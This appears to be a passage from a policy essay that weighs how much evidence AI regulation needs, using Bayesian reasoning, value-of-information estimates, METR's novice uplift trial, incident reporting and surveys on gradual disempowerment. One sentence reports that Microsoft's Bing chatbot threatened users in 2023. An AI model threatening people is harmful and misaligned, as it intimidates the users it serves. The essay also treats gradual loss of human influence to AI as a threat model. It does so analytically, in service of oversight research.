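
In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticize, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal" AI policies should rest on a high standard of evidence about the risks. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do. The novice trial is a good example, because the group with only the internet shows what novices can do without AI.

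Casper and colleagues think that demanding evidence before regulating can prevent governments from ever getting it. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to release. For instance, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Industries have also used calls for proof to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

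A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew safely nine times before it broke apart on its tenth flight in 1986. Even if each flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would have been 39 percent.

These examples are persuasive about the motives of some people who ask for proof, but they cannot show how often a government should act on a warning. Tobacco and the shuttle are famous because the warnings were right, and people forget most of the warnings that came to nothing.

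The more serious objection is that if a lack of evidence is no obstacle, an official can defend any rule by naming a danger that nobody could detect, and an opponent can attack any rule in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues raise concerns that either side could use. They fear that AI will distort culture, but also that a state with the power to protect culture from AI would become less accountable to its citizens.

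By Bayes' rule, a lack of visible signs lowers the probability of a harm less if the harm was unlikely to leave any. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a harm is under way, and nobody has found signs of it. If such a harm would have left visible signs by now 90 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 1 percent. If it would have left them only 20 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 8 percent. The lack of signs is therefore weak evidence against a risk that tends to leave few, but it is never evidence for one. Whoever proposes the rule still has to justify the original 10 percent, for instance with a mechanism whose steps other people can check, and should say in advance which signs they expect and when.

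Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but say it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Bommasani and his co-authors reserved their high standard for highly committal policies, so the two groups could agree on many cheap reporting duties. They would still disagree about a licence or a ban, for which the missing evidence matters most.

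### Paying for information

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting on how people use them, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. An agency can estimate the value of such a requirement from the decision that the evidence might improve.

Suppose a reporting duty costs $50 million, and officials will later decide whether to require a licence for frontier models. The right decision is worth $10 billion more than the wrong one. The duty breaks even if it raises the chance of getting the decision right by half a percentage point:

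$50 million / $10 billion = 0.5%

To judge whether that is plausible, the agency has to say how the reports would change the decision. If officials would not require a licence without new information, and there is a 10 percent chance that this would be a mistake, the reports need to correct the mistake one time in 20 (10% × 5% = 0.5%). But the reports might also raise false alarms. If they led officials to require a licence in 1 percent of the cases where none was needed, the expected loss would be $90 million (90% × 1% × $10 billion). The reports would then have to correct the original mistake 14 percent of the time to cover this loss as well as the cost of the reports.

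The reports would be worth nothing for this purpose if officials would make the same decision whatever the reports contained. That is a real possibility when a president has already decided for or against AI rules, or when an agency collects reports but has nobody to read them.

Experiments can be a very good bargain by this measure. Take a rule that costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a quarter of the large outbreaks that Parry and colleagues asked about. If each killed 100,000 people, a loss of $1.42 trillion at the Department of Transportation's value, the forecasts imply:

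| Yearly chance of an outbreak | Yearly benefit of the rule |
|---|---|
| 0.3% (before the trial) | $1.07 billion |
| 0.2% (after the trial) | $0.71 billion |
| 0.7% (if a later trial found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%) | $2.49 billion |

The rule passes a cost-benefit test before the trial, fails after it, and would pass easily after a strongly positive one. If 0.2 percent is the better estimate, the trial would have saved society $290 million a year by preventing the rule. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. These estimates are the opinions of a few dozen people about all outbreaks that humans cause, including accidents unrelated to AI, so a rule on developers alone would probably prevent fewer outbreaks. Still, the trial would easily repay its cost even if it saved far less than $290 million a year.

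The main difficulty is timing, since four new frontier models came out while the novice trial was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. The post acknowledges that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take them back, so a trial that finds a danger six months later comes too late.

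Incident reports cost less and arrive continuously, and they reveal facts that companies might otherwise prefer not to record. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that if engineers describe possible defects in emails, opposing lawyers may show those emails to a jury. Requiring companies to report only known problems could strengthen their incentive to avoid learning about or recording defects, since a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. Requiring them to test as well reduces that incentive.

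Incident reports would not capture gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI, because there is no distinct incident to report. A register with few entries might therefore reassure officials who should be worried. To track this risk, a government would have to survey organizations regularly on which decisions they leave to AI and how often a person overrules it. If a survey cost $20 million and informed a decision with $10 billion at stake, it would pay for itself by raising the chance of the right decision by only 0.2 percentage points. The surveys would have to start early, because officials cannot measure how far human influence has declined without a baseline.
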